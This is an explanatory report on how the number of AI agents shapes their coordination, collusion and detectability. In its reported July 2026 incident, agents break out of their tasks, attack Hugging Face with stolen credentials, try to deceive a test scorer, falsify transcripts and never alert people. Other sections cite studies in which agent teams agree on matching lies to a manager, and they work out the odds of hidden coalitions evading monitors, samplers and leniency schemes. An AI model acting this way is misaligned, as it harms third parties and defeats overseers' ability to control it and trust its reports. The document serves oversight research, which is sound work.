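In a small group, whichever word gets an early lead by luck soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a large group, the luck averages out and the model's slight biases determine the outcome. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time has a 57% chance of landing mostly heads in three tosses, but a 99.9% chance in 1,001 tosses.

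The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 70B choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White"). Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal. In two of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, both with Llama, groups stopped reaching agreement once they grew large enough.

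Groups larger than these thresholds can still agree, but chance no longer affects which convention they settle on. If a group's leaning happened to favour a harmful convention, a small trial might show it only some of the time, while a large deployment would adopt it every time. The study covered only single words and four older models, so it doesn't show how often that would happen with harmful plans.

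### From agreement to joint work

Agents that agree on a goal still have to divide up the work. De Marzo told Dolan that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and that it does not cover division of labour. Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 test division of labour more directly.

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic used the usual method, assigning agents to particular parts of the code with no contact between them. The swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities, and the agents working without contact found 21.

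The swarm also used far more tokens (words or word fragments), 27 million compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. It still found more vulnerabilities per million tokens, about ten compared with three. But roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code alone, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there.

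Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The experiment can't show that it already does, because the two groups differed in how long they ran and how freely they could choose where to search, as well as in whether they could communicate. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same time and freedom but no forum. On the present evidence, extra effort and a wider search explain most of the difference, and coordination may have added a little. The model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

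Agents can easily divide up a search for vulnerabilities because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's second experiment lacked that advantage, because swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game together. Each agent submitted its changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the shared version. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of these proposals made it into the game. The share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs.

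Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by not working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left other files alone. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a fair amount of code and merged most of it. Assigning roles in advance, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. The merge rate measures only how well the agents could combine their work, and the games were bad in every case.

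Large teams struggle partly because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of agents, as *Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems* points out. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 80 agents form 3,160. Suppose any two agents' work has a 1% chance of clashing, and clashing work is lost. An agent's work then survives 91% of the time in a team of ten, but only 45% of the time in a team of 80.

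This would give a coalition both a minimum and a maximum size. The hidden software in the earlier example needed the work of 20 agents before an audit. With these clashes, it would need a team of 26. Output would peak in a team of 100, which would do about 37 agents' worth of work. Larger teams would produce less, and a team of more than 253 could not finish in time. No team of any size could finish a job that needed 40 agents' worth of work by the deadline.

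A sensible coalition would leave surplus members idle, so the maximum matters mainly for jobs near or above the peak. The maximum also rises as agents get better at avoiding clashes. If keeping to separate files cut the chance of a clash to 0.1%, the software would need only 21 agents, and output would keep rising until the team had about 1,000. However, Anthropic's swarms could openly use a forum and a shared code store, and members of a coalition that had to hide its messages would probably clash more often.

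## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, running their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. Unlike the swarms that Anthropic had given a forum and a shared job, these agents organised themselves, so the attack is the best available evidence of what a large unauthorised coalition can do.

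Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

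### How the group grew

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents but never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

Most of the agents on the board also had the same problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and at least some of these were impossible because of flaws in the test. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted the first request for help.

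| Time since the first message | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days | about 1,200 | more than 70,000, including files |

The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three, so its growth didn't accelerate as an epidemic's would. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further sets of agents on July 10 and 11. Agents in the same tests had started another board about five hours before this one, but it never became as popular, and Wijk and colleagues don't explain why.

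Participation in the attack grew much more suddenly. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet and shared them. Some agents spent the rest of the day trying to use them, with limited success. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's systems to release data that they should have protected, and a second agent did the same and posted the result. Participation then climbed from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%.

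The 90% figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 58% of all 1,200 agents that ever used the board joined the attack. The others presumably include many that had stopped running before it started or arrived after it had faded.

The agents may have been responding to the news rather than to each other, although the jump looks like one of Granovetter's cascades. Hundreds of them could read the news at about the same time, and learning that the attack worked could have been enough to persuade most of them. That would be closer to Vaid's experiments, where one accepted cheat was often enough to get an agent to cheat. Some agents did consider what the others were doing. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The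 incident can't separate the two causes, because no agents saw proof that the attack worked without also seeing others take part.

### What the numbers added

A large group could keep working after individual members stopped. Each agent had a limited budget for its task. About ten hours after the first message, as the founder of the board was using up its budget, a copy with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent its notes and unfinished projects to the new agent. Such a handover means that the length of one session no longer limits a job, but it requires at least two agents.

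The successor then became a coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. These made up roughly 20% of all assignments on July 9 and 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also specialised, with some looking for weaknesses, others searching for credentials, and others maintaining shared tools.

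Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. For example, the group wanted to know how scoring worked, but scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. An agent that tested this could pass the result to others but couldn't use it. Coordinators therefore appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little budget left or already expected to fail. One recruit had to accept "permadeath" before going ahead. Another tried to postpone its trial by two hours, and a recruiter pressed it to keep its promise because the result would save "hundreds".

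These trials need at least two agents, one to take the risk and one to use the result. A large population helps because it nearly always contains some agents with little to lose, and because the rest can continue when one fails. On July 9, one agent tried to force its own environment to restart and never reported back. Others soon warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. In the trials on scoring, every recruit on July 10 seems to have failed. The one that succeeded on July 11 had help from about a dozen others and revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

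Pooling observations had mixed results too. Agents' environments sometimes restarted without warning, and no single agent saw enough restarts to work out why. When they compared notes, some agents' reports disproved an early theory that memory errors were the cause. But agents also drew confident conclusions from a handful of cases. One predicted a wave of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave didn't come.

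Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents as a group reached several milestones that even long-lived agents of similar ability "likely would not have been able to accomplish on their own". OpenAI says that pooling work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Neither measured this difference. Wijk and colleagues also can't be sure how hard the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

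The agents wasted a good deal of effort. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A second agent complained that another agent's traffic was blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

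The attack itself was the largest waste. Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that answer, so a single agent could have passed its test by submitting it. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so most of their later projects aimed to use deception to pass a check that didn't exist. The board spread both the solution and the mistaken belief to all the agents at once.

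### Why agents joined and why few refused

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
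| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the published accounts disagree about motive, since Hugging Face's analysis concluded that the attacker was looking for solutions to cheat with. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably more accurate, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from activity on its servers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass their test. Neither report suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face or to escape human control for its own sake.

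The investigators noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks. The payoffs partly explain the lack of free-riding. A general way to fool the scorer would have benefited every agent with an impossible task, and an agent that expected to fail lost little by contributing. One agent with a large budget left hesitated before a trial that would end its run, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

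Agents contributed less reliably when they still had something to lose. The agent that first proposed the trials on scoring prepared a riskier one of its own, but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It had estimated a less than 5% chance that the trial would be useful and perhaps a more than 20% chance that it would spoil the agent's own result. The agent was comparing *k* with *V*, as in Oliver and colleagues' theory, even though it belonged to a group of near-identical copies, so sharing weights hadn't given the agents entirely the same interests.

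Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of refusals.

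The agents' own rules sometimes let a single agent block an action. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The same deference could also lead an agent to proceed. One that had stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face continued after another agent wrote "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

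Only three to six agents considered alerting people to what was happening, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. Because nearly all the agents were copies of one model in similar circumstances, their failure to alert people is better evidence about that model than about AI agents in general.

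### Looking for a critical number

The incident doesn't show how many agents the attack required, because nobody has published a comparable run with fewer. A proper test would give the same tasks and budgets to the same models in groups of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000. Even a smaller run from OpenAI's records would be hard to interpret if its tasks were different. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says agents were more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. A hundred agents with impossible tasks and large budgets might therefore form a bigger coalition than a thousand with ordinary tasks and budgets.

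Scaling the numbers down doesn't solve the problem either. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so no more than 6% of the agents joined the board. At that rate, at most 30 agents would join in a run of 500. But agents found the board partly through traces left by other agents, so the rate would probably be lower in a smaller run.

According to the record, different parts of the incident needed different numbers of agents. Communication needed only two, one to post and one to reply. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced this first step, in which stuck agents ask for help on a shared board, but not the later steps.

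The first successful attack on Hugging Face was closer to a best-shot effort, because one agent's discovery was enough for everyone. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part at the time, or roughly 100 if that share applies to the 533. The other 600 or so attackers came later, so this step can't have required 700 agents. It may have required very few, although the successful agent was following up a request from the board and could use tools that others had built. Having more agents search would still have made success more likely.

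The agents shared more of the work of moving through Hugging Face's systems, and an accident provides a weak test of whether this required many agents. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon afterwards. Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The drop would fit a plan that depends on many agents, or on a few coordinators, but the remaining agents also had less reason to continue because the attack had found little about the scorer. The smaller group was still dangerous, as it gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own internal services on July 13.

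*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, attributes the harm to several kinds of misbehaviour, some not especially serious on their own, that compounded over many thousands of runs. On this view, large numbers mattered mainly because they made rare events likely and let other agents build on each one. The chance of an attack would then rise with every added agent, with no sharp threshold.

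### How far to trust the record

The counts are more reliable than the judgements about what coordination achieved. Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check for gaps, they took 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found 99. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The count of 700 attackers is less certain than the count of 1,200 participants because an AI classifier decided which agents had joined the attack.

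Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was, which makes it harder to tell how much the number of agents mattered.

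The agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation's scope excluded what the agents did after July 13, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

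### What people made of it

Ajeya Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one that had created some helpers. After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident was far more severe than any earlier publicly known misalignment incident. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months before, it felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In the feared route to takeover, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They then bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while people hand over more and more of the work. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of sustaining such a hidden operation, though not necessarily a takeover, within about six months.

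In this reading, scale and cooperation are two of several signs of severity, along with ambition and deceptiveness. The reading doesn't depend on a critical number, but it does depend on agents becoming much more secretive. In July the agents tried hard to deceive the automated scorer but seldom tried to deceive people. According to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and said the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting hidden operations at OpenAI after July 12. That consistency is weak support, because the outside investigators didn't examine that period.

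OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" but also an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Parts of that combination weren't rare, since agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May and built a new message board within days of OpenAI clearing the first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

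Others dismissed the incident as hype, or as negligence that better security would fix. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money agrees that OpenAI's negligence made the attack possible but argues that this misses the point, citing Cotra's remark that such coordination has appeared at a lower level of AI ability than expected. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them worked together once they could. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats that cooperation as encouraging and describes an attempt to direct a similar swarm at useful research.

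The best support for OpenAI's view is a later test, in which it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. If that reduction applied evenly to every agent, a run of the same size would have about seven attackers instead of 700. That would help greatly against a strategy that needs hundreds of agents, but a single agent made the first breakthrough at Hugging Face.

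## How numbers change the chance of discovery

None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board alerted a person. People who doubt theories about large human conspiracies often argue that someone would have talked. If the same were true of AI agents, a plan that needs many of them would be easier to discover than one that needs few, because each new member adds labour but could also expose the coalition.

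### How long people keep secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly human conspiracies come to light. He assumed that each conspirator has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. The chance that at least one of *N* conspirators leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes used this as a yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

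*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least even odds of exposure by then.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
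| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest of these figures, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years if it has no more than about 2,500 members, for ten years if it has no more than 1,250, and for a century if it has no more than 125.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that these estimates are unreliable. Grimes could only sample secrets that had failed, which makes *p* too high, but he also counted whole institutions, which makes it too low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and if only 300 of them knew, the estimate would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators. But he also assumed that all 411,000 people working for NASA would have known about a faked Moon landing, while Hagen thinks a few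 hundred might have been enough. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that the argument can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members.

The magazine *Little Atoms* reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong, and it questioned why a person's chance of leaking should stay constant for years. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size and left the results for constant groups as they were. Even for constant groups, the yearly rate of exposure can't exceed one, so the formula gives a conspiracy of everyone on Earth a 37% chance of lasting a year. The formula works well enough for small groups, but the estimates of *p* are weak evidence about AI agents.

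### A minimum and a maximum size

Suppose each member of a coalition independently has a 2% chance of exposing it before the plan is complete. A coalition of *n* members then stays secret with probability 0.98^*n*, which is 67% for 20 members and under 2% for 200. The probability falls below one half at the 35th member. A plan that needs 20 agents therefore has at least even odds of staying secret if the coalition has 20 to 34 members. A plan that needs 50 cannot reach even odds at any size, because a group of 50 stays secret only 36% of the time and larger groups do so less often.

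| Chance that each member leaks | Secrecy with 20 members | Secrecy with 200 members | Workable sizes if the plan needs 20 | Workable sizes if it needs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 20 to 692 | 50 to 692 |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | 20 to 68 | 50 to 68 |
| 2% | 67% | 1.8% | 20 to 34 | none |
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% | none | none |

A best-shot strategy has no fixed minimum, but leaks can still rule it out. In the security-filter example, where each agent succeeds 5% of the time, 14 agents were enough for even odds. If each agent also has a 2% chance of exposing the attempt, the chance of succeeding without exposure peaks at 44%, with 25 agents. Halving the leak probability to 1% gives any group of 18 to 65 agents at least even odds.

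Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, found something like a minimum effective size for malicious groups in a simulated social network. One malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while more than ten increased it, even though the researchers held the total number of malicious interactions constant. In larger groups, each additional agent increased the spread by less, so a group that feared discovery would have little reason to keep growing.

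When agents pool their labour, the effect of their numbers on secrecy depends on when the risk of discovery arises. The hidden software from the first section took 40 agent-days to write. If each agent has a 2% chance of leaking for every day it works on the software, the chance of keeping the secret is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, whether 20 agents work for two days or one works for 40. If the main risk instead comes from recruiting agents, a larger coalition is more likely to be discovered.

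### When copies keep the same secret

These calculations assume that members leak independently. If copies of one model all make the same choice, and leak in 2% of situations, a coalition of 200 stays secret 98% of the time, the same as a coalition of one, so there is no longer a maximum size.

Weaker correlation can have nearly the same effect. Suppose that in one situation out of ten, each copy has a 20% chance of leaking, and that in the other nine no copy ever leaks. Each copy's average chance of leaking is still 2%. Coalitions of 20 and 200 both stay secret about 90% of the time. The extra copies barely improve the overseers' chance of discovering the plan, because a coalition of 20 is already almost certain to leak in the risky situation and no copy leaks in the others.

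This also limits what we can infer from the lack of reports in July. If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the lack of reports would make it unlikely that each had more than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. For near-identical copies in similar circumstances, it is closer to one observation than to 1,200 separate ones.

Members can also reduce the risk of a slip by agreeing on what to say. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated investment firm. An agent received an illegal tip about a merger, decided whether to trade, and then reported its reasons to a manager, who asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance. The researchers compared single agents with teams of three, in which one gathered information, one proposed a strategy and one made the decision. They used seven open-weight models and varied the instructions and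 the pressure on the agents.

Single agents made the trade, hid the reason and kept lying under questioning in 31% of runs, while teams did so in 62%. Most of the increase came from teams making the trade more often, in 68% of runs compared with 35% for single agents. Among those that had submitted a false report, teams were also more likely to maintain it when questioned (99.8%, compared with 96.5% of single agents). If all three team members had to answer and each independently kept to the story at the single agents' rate, all three would have done so only about 90% of the time.

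The transcripts suggest that this happens because copies can agree on a story before they answer. In one, copies of Gemma 3 27B discussed the manager's question privately. One message began "Deny, deny, deny", and the agents then sent matching denials. In another, copies of a DeepSeek model agreed to claim that they had traded only after the merger became public. Onyame and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often teams made such agreements. Questioning the members separately, before they can confer, would prevent these agreements, but copies might still invent the same excuse.

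The researchers also developed a training method called PACT. They first trained the smallest model in each family on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. They gave the other models similar training, then had each one write its own answers and adjusted its next-word probabilities towards those of the small honest model. Honesty examples alone cut persistent lying by teams from 62% to 30%, and the full method cut it to 15%. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

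Training is useful against copies because one change to the weights reaches all of them, but the copies may also share any failures that remain. When the firm threatened the agents with closure and deletion, teams trained with PACT still lied persistently in 28% of runs. This evidence comes from one simulated task and from models well behind the current frontier, so it is unclear how well the method would work on stronger agents.

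### Plans made of harmless parts

Overseers can monitor what agents write and do without waiting for a leak, but checking one agent at a time may not reveal a shared plan. Suppose a coalition wants to hide a failed safety test. One agent reruns the test, which is routine. Another shortens how long the company keeps old logs, ostensibly to save space. A third deletes the first result while tidying a folder. A reviewer could reasonably approve each action. Only someone who sees all three would notice that the failed result is gone and can't be recovered.

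Pooling also strengthens signals that are too weak to use alone. Suppose an agent opens a file it doesn't need on 5% of ordinary days and on 15% of days when a coalition is active. An alarm based on one agent would catch the coalition 15% of the time and sound falsely on 5% of ordinary days. Among 100 agents, about five would open the file on an ordinary day and about 15 when a coalition is active. An alarm that sounds when at least ten agents open it would catch the coalition 94% of the time and sound falsely on 3% of ordinary days.

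Regulators already screen bids in human electricity and procurement markets for patterns that may not be visible in a single bid, such as unusually similar prices or bidders taking turns to win. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes this screening and proposes recording AI agents' messages, actions and any use of shared memory, so that overseers can look for patterns across the whole group.

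Correlation makes this harder. If a shared instruction leads all 100 copies to open the file on one ordinary day in 20, the alarm sounds falsely on those days whatever threshold the overseers set. Idowu and colleagues consider telling coordination from correlation the fundamental problem in monitoring AI agents. As one check, they suggest repeating the episode with communication cut off. If the pattern disappears, messages probably caused it. If it remains, the agents may only share a harmless habit, or they may be acting together harmfully without messages.

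Agents may also change their behaviour once they know what overseers look for. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a detector based on GPT-4 checked each agent's history of actions, and the platform banned any agent flagged as malicious. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3% over repeated checks, as the remaining agents saw the bans and began to imitate ordinary users. Even 94.7% is only a modest improvement on flagging nobody, which would have been 90% accurate because nine-tenths of the agents were harmless at the start.

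### Reviewing a random sample

A company with many agents may not be able to read every transcript closely. If 1% of its agents take part in a plan, a random sample of 300 agents has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The required sample is about the same for 10,000 agents as for a million, because it depends on the share that takes part. Among a given number of agents, a plan with a higher critical number is therefore easier to find. With 10,000 agents, the sample would probably include a member of a coalition of 100, but it would include a member of a coalition of five only 14% of the time.

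The 95% figure assumes that the reviewer recognises a participant when it sees one.

| Chance that the reviewer recognises a participant | Chance of finding one in 300 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

A less perceptive reviewer can make up for its mistakes by reading more, as long as the mistakes are independent. They may not be if the reviewer runs on the agents' own model. Suppose it recognises a certain kind of plan in half of all situations and never recognises it in the other half. Its average success rate is still 50%, but its chance of finding a participant in 300 reviews is about 48%, instead of the 78% it would be with independent mistakes. More reading can't raise this chance above 50%, because in half of all situations the reviewer misses every participant.

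If the reviewer is a copy of the agents, it could share their willingness to collude, which could be worse than sharing their blind spots. If something in the situation makes most copies willing to join a coalition, it may also make the reviewer willing to protect it, so the review would fail when the coalition was largest. Using a different model as the reviewer should help, although models from different companies also share many errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much less a reviewer detects when it is a copy of the agents it reviews.

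### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Pooled monitoring needs some measure of what a coalition has done. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides one for tasks in which the agents are supposed to cooperate, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. Each task has a known scoring rule, so the researchers can calculate an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have scored by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of its members. Separately, an AI judge rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

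In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no instruction to collude. Across 19 models, the judge's ratings were an average of 0.51 higher than in runs with only a public channel. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, and 19 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time.

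Nakamura and colleagues describe most of the models as prone to unprompted collusion, but their statistics support this only for what the agents said, not for what they achieved. Some of those messages may have been innocent. In one private message, for example, an agent suggested that the pair avoid choosing duplicate tasks, which would help everyone. The researchers found an increase in advantage for GPT-4.1 mini over 50 paired runs, but they had picked that model because it looked promising in the first experiment.

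Even when the researchers told agents to favour their coalition, the agents often didn't act on the collusive plans in their messages. In other cases, agents gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore flag some plans that are never carried out and miss some coalitions that succeed. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. This is a reason to review influential agents more often than random sampling would.

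Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported any secret agreement about tasks to the whole group. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, the monitor cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. It ran on the same model as the agents, so a reviewer can be useful even when it shares their weights. But its job was easy, because it knew which channel to read and had to flag every private agreement, harmful or not. It had no instruction to collude, so the test can't show what happens when the reviewer is as willing to collude as the agents.

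### Giving agents a reason to report

Human authorities also try to turn members of a conspiracy against each other. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess to a price-fixing cartel escapes punishment, and firms that confess later get smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues cite MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of European truck makers. They propose similar rules for AI agents, under which the first to report would get immunity and the rest would face penalties such as lower scores or the loss of tools.

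Leniency works better against large groups if the members choose independently. Suppose each member of a coalition gains 10 if the plan succeeds and loses 20 if another member reports it, while a member that reports gets 0. If each of the others has a 2% chance of reporting, staying silent is the better choice in groups of up to 21. In larger groups, someone else is too likely to report, so each member does better to report first. A reward of 5 for reporting lowers the limit to 10 members.

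Copies may lack the fear that drives this race to report. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does can stay silent without worrying that they will report. Copies that care only about a common goal have even less reason to accept a personal reward. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can reset or slightly modify an agent to erase its record, which weakens the threat of punishment.

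A reporting channel may help more because it doesn't depend on fear. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when betraying it has few drawbacks and brings large rewards. A simple, private way to contact a person would reduce those drawbacks, and some of the agents in July had seen no easy way to contact one. If such a channel raised each agent's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 2%, the chance that a coalition of 200 stays secret would fall from 82% to less than 2%. With copies, the improvement could be much smaller. Operators could measure it by sending test invitations and counting how many agents report them.

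False reports would make the channel less useful. If 10,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of filing a mistaken report on any day, people would receive about ten mistaken reports a day, while genuine ones may be rare. A coalition could file more false reports to waste reviewers' time or discredit honest agents. Idowu and colleagues warn that large rewards would invite agents to take turns colluding and reporting. They also point out that an agent may not recognise its own behaviour as collusion, and so would not report it. It therefore seems better to offer little or no reward for reports and to check each one against logs that the agents can't alter.

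Most of these proposals have not been tested on language-model agents. Idowu and colleagues also suggest whistleblowers, agents that watch the others and score points only by detecting collusion. If the whistleblowers ran on a different model, they would be less likely to share the coalition's motives. But they would have to detect the plan from outside, so they would face the same difficulties as any other monitor.

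## What caps and partitions can achieve

A company that can't count on catching a coalition can try to keep it from growing to the size it needs. The obvious way is to run fewer agents, but a company can limit at least four numbers:

- agents running at one time
- agents able to send each other messages
- agents sharing a resource, such as a file store, a login or a code repository
- agents with the same model or the same task

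In the July test, OpenAI meant none of its tens of thousands of agents to communicate, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 of them built a message board on it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with the same task sometimes formed "exact task teams" to solve it or cheat on it together.

A cap also has to account for time. If a company runs at most 100 agents at once and each runs for two hours, up to 1,200 different agents can run every day. They can work as one group if they can leave each other notes. The count can also be wrong when agents start other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where an operator stops an agent but the agents it started keep running unnoticed.

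### How much a cap helps

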